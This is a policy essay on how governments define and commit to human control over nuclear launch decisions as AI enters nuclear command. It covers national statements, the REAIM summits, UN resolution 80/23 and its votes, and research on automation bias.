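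However, two months later Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, though his statement left out the words about informing and executing that decision. China had also endorsed the vaguer document in The Hague. Its behaviour is consistent with accepting the principle but not wanting a text that covers its warning and command systems.

The third summit met in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Its outcome document, "Pathways to Action", has 28 paragraphs and does not mention nuclear weapons. Only 35 of the 85 states attending signed on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45 signatories, including France, Britain and Pakistan but not the United States or China. Every earlier REAIM document had the support of at least one of those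 two.

The governments in A Coruña left out the Seoul sentence on nuclear weapons but did not explicitly renounce it. REAIM presents the new document as building on the Blueprint and putting its principles into practice. But the new text has a general rule that the "nature and degree of human involvement" should suit the context, the function and the technology. The Seoul sentence applied specifically to nuclear weapons and did not vary with context. Without it, a government could argue that the general rule covers nuclear weapons too.

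*The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (Harjani and Liu, 2026) finds the omission unsurprising, because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. The paper is discussing a September 2025 recommendation by REAIM's own expert commission for a legally binding agreement on human control of nuclear use. Its explanation accounts well for the missing treaty but less well for the missing sentence, which four nuclear-armed states had already endorsed in a non-binding form. France, Britain and Pakistan would have given up nothing by repeating it, and within a few months the United States had made much the same promise in its own national report. The drafters may have left it out in the hope of attracting more signatures, but if so, they did not get them.

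### The missing five-power declaration

The five nuclear-weapon states have never issued a joint statement on human control, but they have agreed on short texts before. In May 2000 they declared that they were not targeting their nuclear weapons at any state, a claim outsiders could not check. In the *P5 statement on preventing nuclear war and avoiding arms races* (White House, 2022), they called avoiding war between them and reducing strategic risks their "foremost responsibilities". A sentence about human control would fit alongside either statement.

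In June 2024 the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) helped convene non-government experts from China, France, Russia, the UK and the US to discuss AI in nuclear command. According to GCSP's *P5 Experts Roundtable* (2024), the five governments had been unable to agree even on a high-level declaration. The organisers attributed the governments' caution to secrecy, competition, a belief that the technology was immature and, in some cases, denial that there was any risk. They still concluded that a declaration "ought to be achievable", because the five had already made such statements individually or, for the three Western powers, jointly.

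That argument was too generous in June 2024, when China had not yet made the Lima statement and Russia had published nothing similar. It is much stronger now that all five states have said something, because their governments would only have to find the overlap in wording each has already approved.

The experts' other condition was that the five keep this issue separate from their other disputes. That is in some tension with another point in the summary, where many of the same experts insisted that nobody could discuss AI in nuclear command separately from cyberattacks and threats to satellites. They may well be right about the technology, since a hacked warning system is dangerous whether or not it uses AI. But a negotiation that had to settle all of this first would probably never get to the sentence on human control.

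Diplomacy among the five offers little encouragement. In its 2026 national report, Russia made clear that it would not pursue risk reduction through the group, according to Strategic Simplicity. The group met that year in Casablanca, but Liang and Flatoff's *Diplomats Prepare for Difficult Nonproliferation Treaty Conference* found no signs of progress. Arms Control Today reported that the United States said in April it had sent the others detailed proposals on "transparency, risk reduction, and nuclear testing", but the United States did not include AI among its examples. China would rather have the five renounce the first use of nuclear weapons, and in 2024 it again proposed a treaty or political statement to that effect. The NPT review conference, a natural place for a joint statement, ended without an agreed outcome for the third time running.

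Bad relations cannot be the whole explanation, because three of the five still agreed on the Shenzhen declaration, which left out human control.

### Promises made separately and together

Seven nuclear-armed states now accept, at least in public, that a person should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and none of them defends leaving that decision to AI. No disaster prompted their statements. The United States, the United Kingdom and France made their commitments in 2022, China and Pakistan followed, and Russia and India stated their positions in early 2026.

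The count of seven somewhat overstates the agreement, because three of the governments share a single text and Pakistan mostly endorsed what others had said. The agreement is also firm only on the launch decision itself. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan have accepted that human control should extend to the warnings before the decision and the orders after it, but China and India have not said so, and Russia's wording is too general to tell. Most uses of AI that armed forces are considering involve those earlier and later steps.

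The joint texts have progressed much less, and some are weaker than earlier ones. The United States dropped the sentence on nuclear weapons from its declaration in 2023. The Seoul summit text included it again, but the A Coruña summit text omitted it. The Lima statement is the only joint commitment that includes a rival of the United States, and it is also one of the narrowest.

A government that issues its own statement can choose its own verb, leave "control" undefined and quietly change the wording later, as the United States did between 2022 and 2026. A shared text gives other governments a reason to ask whether everyone means the same thing by it. Kimball observes that the major nuclear powers have not held sustained talks with one another on how each would put the principle into practice. Issuing separate statements has let them put off those talks.

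Still, the separate statements may be a response to outside pressure. In December 2025 the General Assembly passed a resolution urging nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming human control if they had not yet done so. Harjani and Liu report that none of the nuclear-armed states supported it. Within five months India and Russia had each made their clearest statement on human control. The timing could be a coincidence, and the review conference gave Russia a separate reason to write something. But a government that refuses to vote for a rule and then announces that it already follows it is at least aware that other states expect compliance.

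## What human control requires in hard cases

Governments and diplomats use "human control" for at least three requirements. The narrowest, in the 2024 US–China statement and a February 2026 Indian speech, covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2022 allied wording covers every action "critical to informing and executing" that decision. The UN General Assembly's December 2025 resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, calls for human oversight of the whole command system.

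All three wordings rule out a computer that starts a nuclear war on its own. They differ on arrangements that a nuclear-armed state might find more tempting, such as an AI that drafts strike options or a launch system that a leader switches on before an attack he may not survive.

### What each wording covers

A rule that covers only the launch decision is satisfied when a person makes that decision, even if they know little and have little time to think.

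The allied wording also covers earlier and later steps, but how far it extends depends on the meaning of "critical". Su and colleagues found that no government had fully explained which actions it meant. One definition comes from the debate about conventional autonomous weapons. In 2015 the International Committee of the Red Cross told governments that people should keep significant control over a weapon's critical functions, which it defined as selecting and attacking targets. For nuclear weapons, that definition would cover the target list and the launch but not the warning of an attack, although a false warning is one of the likelier ways for software to cause a nuclear war.

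The Assembly's wording covers routine functions as well as critical ones. According to a United Nations account of the committee vote, the draft demanded "human control and oversight" of nuclear command systems, whether or not they use AI. But overseeing a system requires less than taking part in each action. A government could arguably meet the oversight requirement by testing the software, monitoring its performance and keeping the ability to switch it off, much as a railway company oversees automatic signals without approving each one.

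This wording also depends on what a state counts as part of the system. Su and colleagues note that the American definition of NC3 includes the infrastructure for planning, decision-making and directing forces, while in China the term refers mainly to software for technical command systems. An AI model that summarises foreign news for a president's advisers might fall outside both definitions. The allied wording could still cover it, because a summary can be critical to informing a decision whichever office produces it.

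### Five cases

The table applies each wording to five cases, on what seems the most natural reading.

| Case | Control of the decision | Control of every critical action | Oversight of the whole command system |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine launches on sensor data | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
| A leader has minutes to approve an attack warning produced by AI | Allows | Forbids, unless people check the warning first | Allows, if people supervise the warning system |
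| AI drafts the menu of strike options | Allows | Allows, if planners can properly review the draft | Allows, if people supervise the software |
| A leader switches on a launch system in advance and may then die | Unclear | Forbids | Probably forbids |
| A nuclear-armed vehicle steers itself after an authorised launch | Allows, unless it chooses its own target | Unclear | Probably allows |

Only the launch on sensor data gets the same answer everywhere. The Assembly's resolution addresses it directly, urging nuclear-weapon states, in a passage Kimball quotes, to declare that command systems using AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". But a state could technically comply by adding an officer who must press a button whenever the machine signals, which would be very close to the case of a leader approving an AI warning.

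A rule that covers only the decision permits that arrangement, however little time the leader has. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said that during the fighting with India in May 2025, Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead. Someone who approved a nuclear strike in that time would have decided only in a formal sense. The allied wording is stricter because it also covers informing the decision, which includes producing a warning. The United States complies with it as long as the warning teams at NORAD and Strategic Command assess the evidence themselves. It would not comply if software replaced the teams and sent its conclusion straight to the president.

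Kimball would go further on strike options than any of the three wordings. He wants states to keep AI out of choosing targets for nuclear war plans and out of "adaptive" targeting, which means choosing new targets once a nuclear war has begun. Under the allied wording, whether AI may draft strike options depends on when it is used, even if the software is the same. In peacetime, American commands nominate and vet targets and the secretary of defense has to approve the plans, so people have plenty of time to find a strange option in a machine's draft. During an attack they might have minutes, and the president could receive options that nobody had properly examined.

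A human reviewer would also have trouble noticing what the software left out. A president can reject a bad option on the list, but may never learn of a more limited one that the software ranked too low to include.

The hardest case is a launch system that a leader switches on in advance. Russia's Perimeter system is the best-known example of something like it. The leader decides in advance to retaliate if an attack happens, but the system determines from sensor data whether one has happened. Defenders of such a system can argue that a person still made the decision, because the machine only checks whether the leader's condition holds. People already give conditional orders of this kind. British prime ministers, for example, write letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. But a commander who opens such a letter has to judge whether the government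 is really gone, and he can hesitate.

*Out of the Loop Again* points out that designers may well give an automated launch system some kind of override. The leader is on the loop while he is alive and able to use it. Once he is dead, which is the situation the system is built for, nobody is on the loop unless someone else can use the override. The rule about the decision leaves room for argument in this case. The allied wording leaves very little, because a machine would both establish that an attack had occurred and carry out the response.

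Su and colleagues raise the example of Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that Russia is reportedly developing. A person would authorise its launch, and it would then navigate by itself. Ballistic missiles also guide themselves, and nobody can recall them. In the allied wording, "executing" a decision cannot mean supervising the weapon until impact, because that would forbid the missiles that all three allies depend on.

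Such a vehicle is still worrying for two reasons. It might choose between targets on the way, in which case a machine would make part of the decision. It could also take days to cross an ocean, long enough for the war to end. The United States has promised to keep a human in the loop for decisions to end nuclear use as well as to start it, and it could hardly keep that promise with a weapon it could not contact.

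### Automation bias

Several answers in the table depend on people checking a machine's output, which they do not always do well. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. It can lead someone to act on bad advice, or to miss a danger because no alarm sounded. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement.

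Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured both in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they had ten or seven seconds to identify each of ten aircraft, with some features partly or fully hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from a source described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in training.

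In the five easier rounds, participants could check the AI's advice against a visual guide, yet cadets still switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. These percentages understate the problem because they include trials in which the AI was right. The researchers estimated that when the AI was wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice in 8.3% of trials and the public in 18.2%, after adjusting for differences between the groups. Military training may explain the gap, but the cadets also took the test in 2025, when people had much more experience of AI than when the public took it in 2022.

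The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure probably overstates their distrust. The researchers counted a rejection whenever a participant didn't switch answers after correct advice, and the number of trials suggests that they included rounds when the participant was already right. Algorithm aversion can still be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after disregarding a correct identification by the ship's combat system.

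More importantly for nuclear command, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the source as extensively tested. Whether the source was an AI or a human made little difference. It is reasonable to give more weight to a tested source, but a government would surely test a nuclear warning system extensively and tell its officers so. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more errors of this kind with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. If so, officers would find it hardest to doubt a warning system that had been right for twenty years.

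A little knowledge of AI may also make people more willing to follow it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran the original version of the experiment on 9,000 adults. They estimated that people changed their answers after 20% of AI recommendations if they had the least background in AI, 25% if they had a moderate background, and 16% if they had the most. These figures include both good and bad advice. Still, a head of state who has read about AI but never tested a model is probably closer to the middle group than to the experts. People also switched more often in the harder rounds.

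Identifying a drawing of an aircraft is very different from deciding whether to start a nuclear war. The stakes might make a president far more careful than a cadet earning course credit. But the cadets could see the evidence, whereas a president would see a summary that the same software might have helped to write. The experiments also didn't test whether people notice a danger when the machine gives no warning. A long habit of relying on automation matters too. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which faults in the Patriot air defence system's automated tracking and identification contributed to three deaths. The operators were used to relying on the automatic settings.

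### What Strategic Command does with AI

US Strategic Command describes its current use of AI mostly as data analysis. Its commander, Admiral Richard Correll, told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning enable "the analysis and interpretation of vast data streams". At an intelligence conference in Florida, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, he said that AI could flag signs of change long before a human analyst would, and provide decision-support tools and wargames that quickly model missions for leaders. He added that AI would not replace people in key decisions.

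Some of this is aspiration. Correll also said that the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in deploying new technology. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) judged in June that, at the Pentagon, nuclear operations were "taking a back seat" to other uses of AI, such as planning, intelligence analysis and office work. The nuclear work that continued included cybersecurity for command systems.

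*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes work on warning that is also under way elsewhere in the American military. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. More recently the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss.

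Using AI to analyse data, detect missiles and model missions does not give a machine control of a launch, so a rule about the decision alone would allow it. But all three uses can inform a decision, so the allied wording bears on work that the American military is already doing. The US government has not explained which of these uses it considers critical.

### Whether confirming is the same as deciding

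Saltini and Pan argue in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024) that without a measurable limit on the risk of an accidental launch, promises to keep a human in the loop offer "little more than an illusion of safety". Errors can pass through a command system even if a person has to approve the result. An operator who trusts the machine too much will confirm its false alarm, and one who distrusts it may hesitate when speed is critical.

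Shanahan adds that leaders may not know AI has shaped their beliefs. Suppose an analyst uses a chatbot to summarise reports about an adversary's forces, and the summary passes through several offices before it reaches the president in an intelligence briefing. If a warning system then reports an attack, the president may think two independent sources agree when software produced both. Shanahan wants American security leaders to require disclosure of any generative AI used in assessments that support nuclear options.

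Human control requires more than confirming a machine's conclusion. If an officer would approve whatever the machine reported, his approval adds nothing. To control the decision, he needs some evidence that does not come from the machine, time to consider it, and the ability to refuse. A 2024 United Nations report on autonomous weapons lists similar conditions, including enough information about the weapon and its circumstances, and the ability to interrupt or deactivate it.

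Saltini and Pan want governments to go beyond the promise and agree on a numerical limit for the risk of an accidental launch. Nuclear-armed states could, for example, agree to keep it below one in ten million per year. American regulators had set a similar benchmark for nuclear power plants by 1986, which was that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once per million years of reactor operation. Engineers would estimate the launch risk with an event tree, which starts from a fault, such as an AI generating false threat data, and follows the chance that each safeguard fails to catch it.

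Here is an example with invented figures. A fault of this kind occurs once in ten years, backup systems miss one in 10,000 of these faults, and human operators miss one in 100 of the faults that the backups miss. If every fault missed by both led to a launch, the annual risk would be 0.1 × 0.0001 × 0.01, or one in ten million, which is exactly the limit. If the operators come to trust the system and start missing one in five, the risk rises twentyfold, even though the machine is the same and a person still approves every warning.

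The calculation shows why the quality of human checking matters, but a numerical limit would make a poor norm on its own. Nobody has the data to estimate these probabilities with much confidence, and a single fault might defeat several safeguards at once. Saltini and Pan concede that the method has trouble with human and organisational failures, and that governments may be unable to quantify the risk. A purely numerical limit would also permit a fully automatic launcher with a low enough error rate, the one case that all three existing wordings forbid.

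### A narrow rule or a broad one

People also misread warnings without AI, so keeping AI out of the process could make a mistaken launch more likely. Agahi describes software that could compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or detect faulty sensor readings. Technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms, so these checks could help. Su and colleagues note that faster processing could also give leaders more time to respond. If software cut the assessment of a launch from three minutes to one, a president would gain two minutes to think.

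He would gain them only if the armed forces left the time unused. Strategic Command has said it wants AI to speed up decisions, and a rival that did the same could cancel out the gain. Agahi also cautions that software may detect a launch accurately but lack the political and military context to judge whether it is a threat. These are good reasons to use AI alongside human analysts, which the allied wording allows. The case for better warning is therefore a stronger argument against a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, which none of the three wordings imposes, than against a broad rule.

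A better argument for a narrow rule is that states are more likely to accept and keep it. Shanahan is concerned about hidden influences, but he describes automated launch authority as "relatively easy to proscribe". A government can renounce it without revealing how its warning system works or giving up software it wants. Scharre and Depp call the US–China statement "a valuable first step". According to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, six nuclear-armed states voted against the Assembly's broader wording, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. The vote is imperfect evidence because governments were responding to the whole resolution, including its call for the total elimination of nuclear weapons.

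A narrower rule would not satisfy every state without nuclear weapons. Su and colleagues report that doubts among these states led to the sentence being removed from the 2023 declaration, because officials feared it could seem to legitimise a human decision to use nuclear weapons.

In the debate on autonomous weapons, Russia objects that "meaningful human control" is legally undefined, and has even called any discussion of the forms and degrees of human involvement inappropriate. Other powers also avoid fixed standards for conventional weapons. Britain says that human involvement will vary with the weapon and the circumstances, and the US Department of Defense refers to "appropriate levels of human judgment". But a rule against automatic nuclear launch does not need the word "meaningful", because it could require a person to order every launch at the time, based on what is happening then.

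A norm also needs a reason that will still hold when the technology improves. The commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", because even the AI for routine operations was not fully worked out. He also said that such powerful weapons require constant human attention. Only the first reason weakens as AI improves, so a government that accepts the second has grounds to refuse even a very accurate machine.

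The narrow rule is probably the better basis for a norm, provided that it covers systems switched on in advance. A government knows whether it has a machine that can launch without a new human order, but it may not know whether its officers check their computers carefully enough. Other governments would also find it hard to condemn a breach that was only a matter of degree. Russia and North Korea might well refuse to include systems switched on in advance, but without them the rule would miss the automatic systems that states have most reason to build.

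A narrow rule does nothing for a leader who has less than a minute to judge a warning, and it may even make his situation seem acceptable. A stricter definition of control would not give him more time either. Kimball also proposes that states move away from plans for prompt retaliation. That would help the leader more, because he could wait to find out whether the warning was true.

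## Votes and campaigns by states without nuclear weapons

The broadest of these wordings came from governments without nuclear weapons. A nuclear war could kill their citizens too, but nobody would consult them about a launch or let them inspect the systems behind it. These governments have a large majority in the UN General Assembly, which Mexico used in 2025 to pass resolution 80/23. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes the resolution as the Assembly's first attempt to address the risks of AI in nuclear command.

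Mexico began consultations in July 2025. On 30 October it presented the draft resolution to the First Committee, where UN members debate disarmament before the full General Assembly votes, and promised that the text would cost nothing and create no new body. fundsforNGOs' *Understanding the UN's Groundbreaking Resolution on AI in Nuclear Command Systems* (2025) names Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta as the other leading sponsors. All six countries belong to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Nuclear powers once tested bombs in what are now Kazakhstan and Kiribati.

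The committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, the opponents were the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

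### What the Assembly asked for

In the first of the resolution's four operative paragraphs, which call for action, the UN General Assembly "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command systems until the world has eliminated nuclear weapons. Despite the word "demands", the Assembly cannot bind its members on such a matter, and the paragraph does not name anyone who has to comply.

The second paragraph, which is more specific, urges the nuclear-weapon states to publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" human control, if they have not already done so. Operationalising human control, beyond affirming it, would mean explaining which people check what and at which step, which no nuclear-armed government has done in any detail. The Assembly also asked these states to inform "relevant forums" about their measures, but only voluntarily and "without prejudice to national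 security". Governments treat nearly everything about nuclear command as a matter of national security, so this exception could cover almost any refusal.

In the strict sense, "nuclear-weapon States" means only the five states that the NPT recognises, so the request in the second paragraph does not apply to Israel or North Korea, which have the most questions to answer.

The third paragraph calls for "common understandings" and confidence-building measures (steps that reassure rivals, such as exchanging information). It leaves this work to existing disarmament bodies and treaty meetings. The fourth paragraph puts the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's next session, in autumn 2026.

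In the resolution's preamble, the Assembly took note of the sentence that China and the United States had agreed on in Lima and urged other governments to make similar declarations. It also quoted the promise by France and Britain to keep people involved in all actions critical to a nuclear decision. None of these four governments voted for the resolution.

### Why they did not vote for it

Many governments explained their votes to the committee. None of the nuclear-armed states that did so argued that a machine should make the launch decision. Israel and North Korea are not among the governments listed as explaining their votes in *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), a record kept by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will.

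According to RSIS, the United States, Britain and France said in a joint explanation that they could not support the text because it did not reflect the potential benefits of AI for nuclear command, and China's reasoning was similar. The complaint is accurate in that the preamble mentions benefits only for disarmament, such as better ways to verify that a state has given up its weapons. It does not mention that software might catch a false alarm.

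Several friendlier governments made the same criticism. Japan said it abstained because a resolution should balance the risks of AI against the opportunities, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Switzerland and Australia voted in favour, though Switzerland thought the text could have better highlighted how AI might help reduce the risk of nuclear war, and Australia also wanted more balance. The resolution does not forbid AI in nuclear command, so a government could support it and still use AI to improve its warning systems. Governments that wanted the text to mention such benefits therefore had good reason to ask for an amendment, but this was a rather weak reason to vote against a demand for human control.

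Russia objected to the initiative as a whole. In the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate calls it "counterproductive to isolate nuclear aspects of AI integration" from the wider question of strategic stability. He also calls the initiative premature because governments have no shared definition of AI or of human control, and says any commitments made without one would be speculative.

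The point about definitions has some merit, and Switzerland made a milder version of it, saying that the text left out what is specific to human control of nuclear weapons. However, Russia told the 2026 NPT review conference, without waiting for a definition, that human judgment plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces.

Russia's remaining objection probably explains more of its opposition. Russia said that such discussions should take place "primarily among states possessing nuclear weapons potential" because the subject is so sensitive. A government with this view would oppose almost any resolution on the subject, however carefully Mexico drafted it.

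India's explanation of its abstention was the most useful to the norm. Its delegate told the committee that "decisions to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans", three months before India's foreign secretary said much the same in Geneva. India abstained because it considered the subject complex, thought AI might improve nuclear command, and believed that "a technology as a whole should not be stigmatized".

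That last concern is reasonable, but a norm against machine launch decisions can stigmatise that one use of AI without stigmatising AI in general. The resolution sometimes blurs this distinction. One paragraph of its preamble lists the technical weaknesses of AI, including malfunction, hacking, bias and hallucinations (false outputs presented as fact), and warns that they could lead to the accidental use of nuclear weapons. Switzerland abstained when the committee voted separately on that paragraph. It argued that the list mixed general computer problems with problems specific to AI, and might overstate the danger by implying that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident.

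According to RSIS, Pakistan objected instead that the text covered only command systems and missed other risks where AI and nuclear weapons meet. It also thought the text overlooked how differently nuclear-armed states run these systems and how much they disclose about them.

### What the voting figures show

The Assembly voted on related subjects on the same day, and the totals help to separate objections to AI rules from objections to disarmament.

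| Resolution | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command (80/23) | 118 | 9 | 44 |
| AI in the military domain generally | 167 | 5 | 5 |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| Treaty banning nuclear weapons | 119 | 45 | 12 |

Resolution 80/23 got almost exactly as many votes in favor as the resolution supporting the ban treaty, and nearly fifty fewer than either of the other texts on AI. This suggests that many governments treated it mainly as a nuclear disarmament resolution. But far fewer governments opposed it than opposed the treaty resolution. Japan, which relies on American nuclear weapons for protection, voted against the treaty resolution but only abstained on 80/23. Switzerland abstained on the treaty resolution and voted for 80/23. Some governments that reject or doubt abolition by treaty were therefore willing to go further on human control.

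The votes also suggest that the Western powers had different motives. The United States and Russia opposed all three texts on AI. Klare reports that the United States, which had voted for a similar resolution in 2024, rejected the general text because it could lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The Trump administration would probably have resisted a UN text on nuclear AI whatever it said about disarmament. Britain and France did not vote against or abstain on either of the other two AI texts, so they seem to object specifically to UN rules about nuclear command.

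Delegations can also ask for a vote on a single paragraph, which lets a government accept part of a text and reject the rest. A Japanese resolution on nuclear disarmament had eighteen such votes in the same session. For resolution 80/23, Reaching Critical Will records only two, one on the paragraph about technical weaknesses and one on the paragraph that put the subject on the next year's agenda. In the Assembly, eight states voted against the agenda paragraph and 44 abstained.

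There was no separate vote on the first paragraph, which demands human control. The United States, Britain, France and Russia all asked for votes on the resolution or parts of it. Any of them could have asked for one on that paragraph and supported it, which would have shown clearly that they accepted the principle despite their objections to the rest. They may have disliked the paragraph's reference to the whole command system, which goes beyond their own promises. They may also have thought that a yes vote would give the Assembly some authority over their arsenals.

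### The review conference and the ban treaty

A majority can pass a UN General Assembly resolution over the objections of every nuclear-armed state. At an NPT review conference, governments decide by consensus, so any one of them can block the final document. States without nuclear weapons therefore have much less control over the text there, as the 2026 conference in New York showed.

Kimball reports that the five nuclear-weapon states "methodically forced the removal" of passages that would have committed them to start disarmament negotiations, or even to pursue discussions urgently. The final draft called on them to engage in "constructive dialogue" that could facilitate future arms control discussions, but the draft still failed. The third paragraph of resolution 80/23 relies on treaty meetings to develop common understandings about human control. Governments that will not promise urgent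 talks about their weapons in general are unlikely to use the same meetings to explain how they command them.

The resolution on military AI in general led to informal exchanges among governments in 2026 on the technology's risks and opportunities. Kimball calls these exchanges inconclusive as well.

The parties to the ban treaty can act without the nuclear powers' consent, because none of those powers has joined. The treaty entered into force in January 2021, and its first review conference was held at the United Nations in the week ending 4 December 2026. On the last day, the 75 parties called on all nuclear-armed countries to ensure that their weapons are under human control, and warned about adding AI and other new technologies to nuclear command systems. This call covers Israel and North Korea, while the second paragraph of resolution 80/23 arguably does not.

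All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to an Associated Press report published by the American radio station 95.5 WSB, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). Twenty-six countries attended as signatories that had not yet ratified the treaty, and 46 came as observers. In all, about three-quarters of the UN's members took part. The observers had not accepted the treaty, and their attendance does not show that they agreed with the conference's call for human control.

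Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, told reporters that the conference had influenced the nuclear powers even though they stayed away. She cited a British inquiry into the treatment of nuclear test veterans, which had opened the week before, and a French law on compensation for test victims, which France expanded during the conference. The timing is suggestive, although Parke has an interest in claiming credit. Both cases also concern past harm to identifiable victims who can testify and vote, and neither required Britain or France to change anything about its current weapons. A campaign against AI launch decisions has no victims to bring to a conference, and it asks governments to limit systems they are still building.

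### Laureates, the Holy See and arms control groups

Groups of Nobel laureates are making these demands too. They have met to discuss nuclear war, and issued declarations in Chicago in July 2025 and in Rome in 2026. In the Chicago declaration, which marked eighty years since the first nuclear test, they asked nuclear-armed states, among other things, to keep meaningful human control over nuclear command. The 2026 assembly was about AI and nuclear war. Kimball was among the speakers at its 14 July session at Castel Gandolfo, the popes' traditional summer residence near Rome. Laureates are not necessarily experts on early warning, but they can get the attention of newspapers and heads of government that would ignore a UN working paper.

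As an observer at the United Nations, the Holy See could not vote on resolution 80/23, but it was among the first to ratify the treaty banning nuclear weapons, in 2017. Its position goes further than demanding human control. In his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, which Kimball quotes, Pope Leo XIV rejects as "erroneous" the belief that security requires nuclear deterrence. In this view, a president who personally ordered a nuclear attack after long thought would still be doing something terribly wrong. Keeping the decision away from machines is a precaution while the weapons exist, and does not make them acceptable.

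Arms control groups work more on the details. Kimball's Arms Control Association has a project on "firebreaks" between AI and nuclear weapons. In his speech, he called the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but "clearly insufficient". He also argued that "changeable national policies and executive orders are inadequate" and called for legislation and international agreements instead. He proposes, for example, that AI used in early warning should have no physical connection to the authority to launch, so that a false alarm could not become a launch order unless a person passed it on. This kind of proposal is good for a norm because it turns the vague word "control" into something engineers can build.

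Kimball also wants the five nuclear-weapon states to freeze their strategic launchers, meaning their long-range missiles and bombers, at current numbers. He counts fewer than 800 each for the United States and Russia, about 550 for China, including missile silos that are still empty, and about 96 for Britain and France combined. He argues that a freeze would make talks on other risks, including AI, easier. It might, but it would also preserve the gap in numbers that China gives as its reason for avoiding nuclear talks.

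### Whether outside pressure helps

RSIS supports the resolution, arguing that "even non-binding resolutions have the potential to establish normative expectations" and that four of the five nuclear-weapon states opposed this one to stop it from doing so. On this view, their votes are evidence that the text mattered. This argument needs some care, because it would count no votes as a sign of the norm's power while also counting yes votes as support for it.

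The governments' statements are better evidence of a norm than their votes. India could have abstained without comment, but it told the committee that people would make its nuclear decisions, and other governments can now quote that statement back to it. A norm depends partly on who feels obliged to explain themselves, and most of the nuclear-armed states did. This was an easy test, though, because they were excusing a vote and not anything they had done with their weapons.

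Outside pressure cannot account for the whole agreement, because the three Western powers and China had all made their promises before Mexico drafted anything. The Assembly was asking them to repeat and explain commitments they had made for their own reasons.

The opposing argument is that the Assembly tied human control, one of the few nuclear subjects on which rivals agree, to disarmament, on which they do not. Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from an Indian think tank, calls the resolution a cautious step limited by rivalry and by the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons. The text gives the criticism some support, since the phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" appears in three of the four operative paragraphs. As a result, six nuclear-armed states are on record as voting against a demand for human control, although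 four of them say they practise it. A future government that wanted to automate its retaliation could cite that vote as proof that it had never accepted the rule.

Disarmament language does not seem to have been the main obstacle, however. Four nuclear-armed states endorsed the Seoul document, which also referred to a world free of nuclear weapons. Unlike 80/23, it used the allied wording on control and came from a process that American allies had organised. The nuclear powers seem to object less to a reference to abolition than to other governments telling them how to run their command systems.

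Mexico could not easily have left out the disarmament language either. Without it, some of the 118 might have feared that they were approving nuclear war if a human made the decision to start it. Zimbabwe told the committee that its vote was not "a license for any use or threat of use" of nuclear weapons, and Iran insisted that reducing risks cannot replace disarmament. Egypt regretted that the text had already lost a considerable part of its ambition, and that the nuclear-weapon states "still elected to turn their back" after Mexico had tried to accommodate them. Softening the text further would have risked losing existing support and probably would not have won more votes.

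The quarrel also seems to have done little damage so far to the agreement among the nuclear powers. The United States and Russia both affirmed human control in their 2026 reports, after voting no, and none of the seven governments has withdrawn its commitment. On present evidence, outside pressure is more useful than harmful, but it has produced general statements and none of the operating details requested in the second paragraph.

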